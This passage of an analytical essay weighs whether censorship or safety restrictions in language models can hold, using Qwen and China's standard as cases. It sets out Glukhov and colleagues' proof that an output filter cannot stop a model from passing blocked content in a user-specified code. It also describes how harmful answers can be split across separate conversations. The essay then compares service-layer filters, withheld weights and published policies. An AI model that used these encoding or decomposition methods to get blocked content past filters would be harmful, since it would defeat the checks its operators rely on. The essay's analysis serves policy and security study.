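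Their second result applies to texts of limited length. Suppose two friends have agreed that "picnic" means "protest". A censor who doesn't know about the agreement can't tell whether "the picnic is at noon" is innocent. The general proof follows the same idea:

1. The filter permits some texts and blocks others.
2. For any permitted text, there is a code that would turn a blocked text into it, and a capable model can apply whatever code a user specifies.
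3. The coded text means the same as the blocked one to a reader who knows the code, so a filter that judges meaning has to block it too.
4. The filter has no way of knowing which codes the reader knows, so every permitted text might be a blocked one in disguise.
5. A filter that never lets a blocked meaning through must therefore block everything. The only other consistent policy is to permit everything.

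The proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the model applies the code correctly, which models often failed to do in 2023 but have become much better at since. It also assumes that the filter sees only the output. A filter that also reads the user's question might notice the instructions for the code, and the proof doesn't cover that case, though the difficulty with programs remains. Finally, it assumes that the model will produce the blocked content, so a refusal trained into the weights can still help.

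The result also rules out only a guarantee that a filter will catch every disguised answer. It is compatible with a filter that catches 99% of them, which would be more than enough for a censor who wants to keep most people uninformed, and useful to a safety team that has other defences.

Glukhov and colleagues add that a user could get harmless pieces of information in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. A filter that examines each answer separately can't detect the combination, even if it checks only for fixed patterns. But the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, so the method helps a knowledgeable attacker more than a history student who has never heard of the censored event.

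A host could still guarantee safe output by allowing only questions and answers that somebody had approved in advance, but the model would then be little more than a large lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues prefer to treat the problem as a computer security problem, where engineers expect some attacks to succeed and try to limit the damage. A host can control who has access, monitor users, and keep untrusted text away from tools that could do harm. Someone who runs downloaded weights privately can ignore all these measures.

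### Choosing an alternative by its aim

A developer who accepts the fragility argument could drop the restriction, move it outside the weights, keep the weights private, or tell users what the model won't discuss, and the best choice depends on the developer's aim.

| Option | Keep most people uninformed | Meet the Chinese standard | Stop a rare dangerous user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded restriction | Works on people who don't notice it | Apparently necessary, not sufficient | Weak once the weights are public |
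| Service-layer filter | Works on the company's own service | Necessary, not sufficient | Helps, especially with monitoring |
| Withheld weights | Prevents private decensoring | Not required | Strong, unless another model will do |
| Published policy | Self-defeating if it lists the subjects | Partly required | Little direct effect |
| No restriction | Abandons the aim | Would probably fail | Leaves other defences to do the work |

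Service-layer filters suit companies that have to react quickly. The Chinese standard recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly, and retraining a model that often would be expensive. Companies that offer a model on a user's own device must also include a keyword filter there and update it when the device goes online.

Withholding the weights is the better choice when a single leak could be disastrous. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes a middle option, with stricter conditions for more advanced models and some weights perhaps available only to verified users. This would preserve some outside research, though a verified user could still leak a copy.

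The benefit also depends on what other developers do. Just Security argues that restricting the spread of models is unlikely to work when developers worldwide publish and adapt them, and that shutting down American open-weight development could be a mistake. This argument is strongest when an equally capable model is already available, and it doesn't show that the first developer to build a model with a dangerous ability should publish the weights.

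Companies may keep weights private for reasons unrelated to safety or censorship. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, and Webster thinks the reason was most likely commercial, since Alibaba sells cloud computing. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its largest models and sought a share of the revenue from other companies that host them.

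Publishing a policy does more to address the loss of trust than to stop censored content from leaking out. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025), an earlier study of chatbot companies' rules, found that vague wording often led to undue restrictions on speech and access to information, though some models had become more open by April 2025. With a precise rule, users can check whether a refusal follows it, and critics can challenge the rule itself.

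von Csefalvay would go further and have developers publish a permanent record of a model's training sources and alignment methods, including any restrictions that a government or company had demanded. China's standard requires some disclosure too. A service has to state its limitations and summarise the models it uses, but nothing in these clauses obliges it to name the forbidden subjects, which would only draw attention to them.

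Dropping the restriction makes most sense when the information is easy to find and no law requires the developer to withhold it. Both conditions hold for information about Tiananmen when a company outside China builds a product on Qwen. The company gains nothing from the censorship and may lose its customers' trust, so the fragility argument is sound in its case, although the drawbacks alone would be reason enough to drop the restriction.

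The answer is less clear when a Chinese developer publishes weights abroad. The restriction stops few foreigners from finding the facts if they look for them, and the Interim Measures don't appear to require it. But most people who download a model don't modify it, so the official account reaches some readers who never think to check it. The Chinese government may consider that a benefit, even though the drawbacks fall on the developer and its users.
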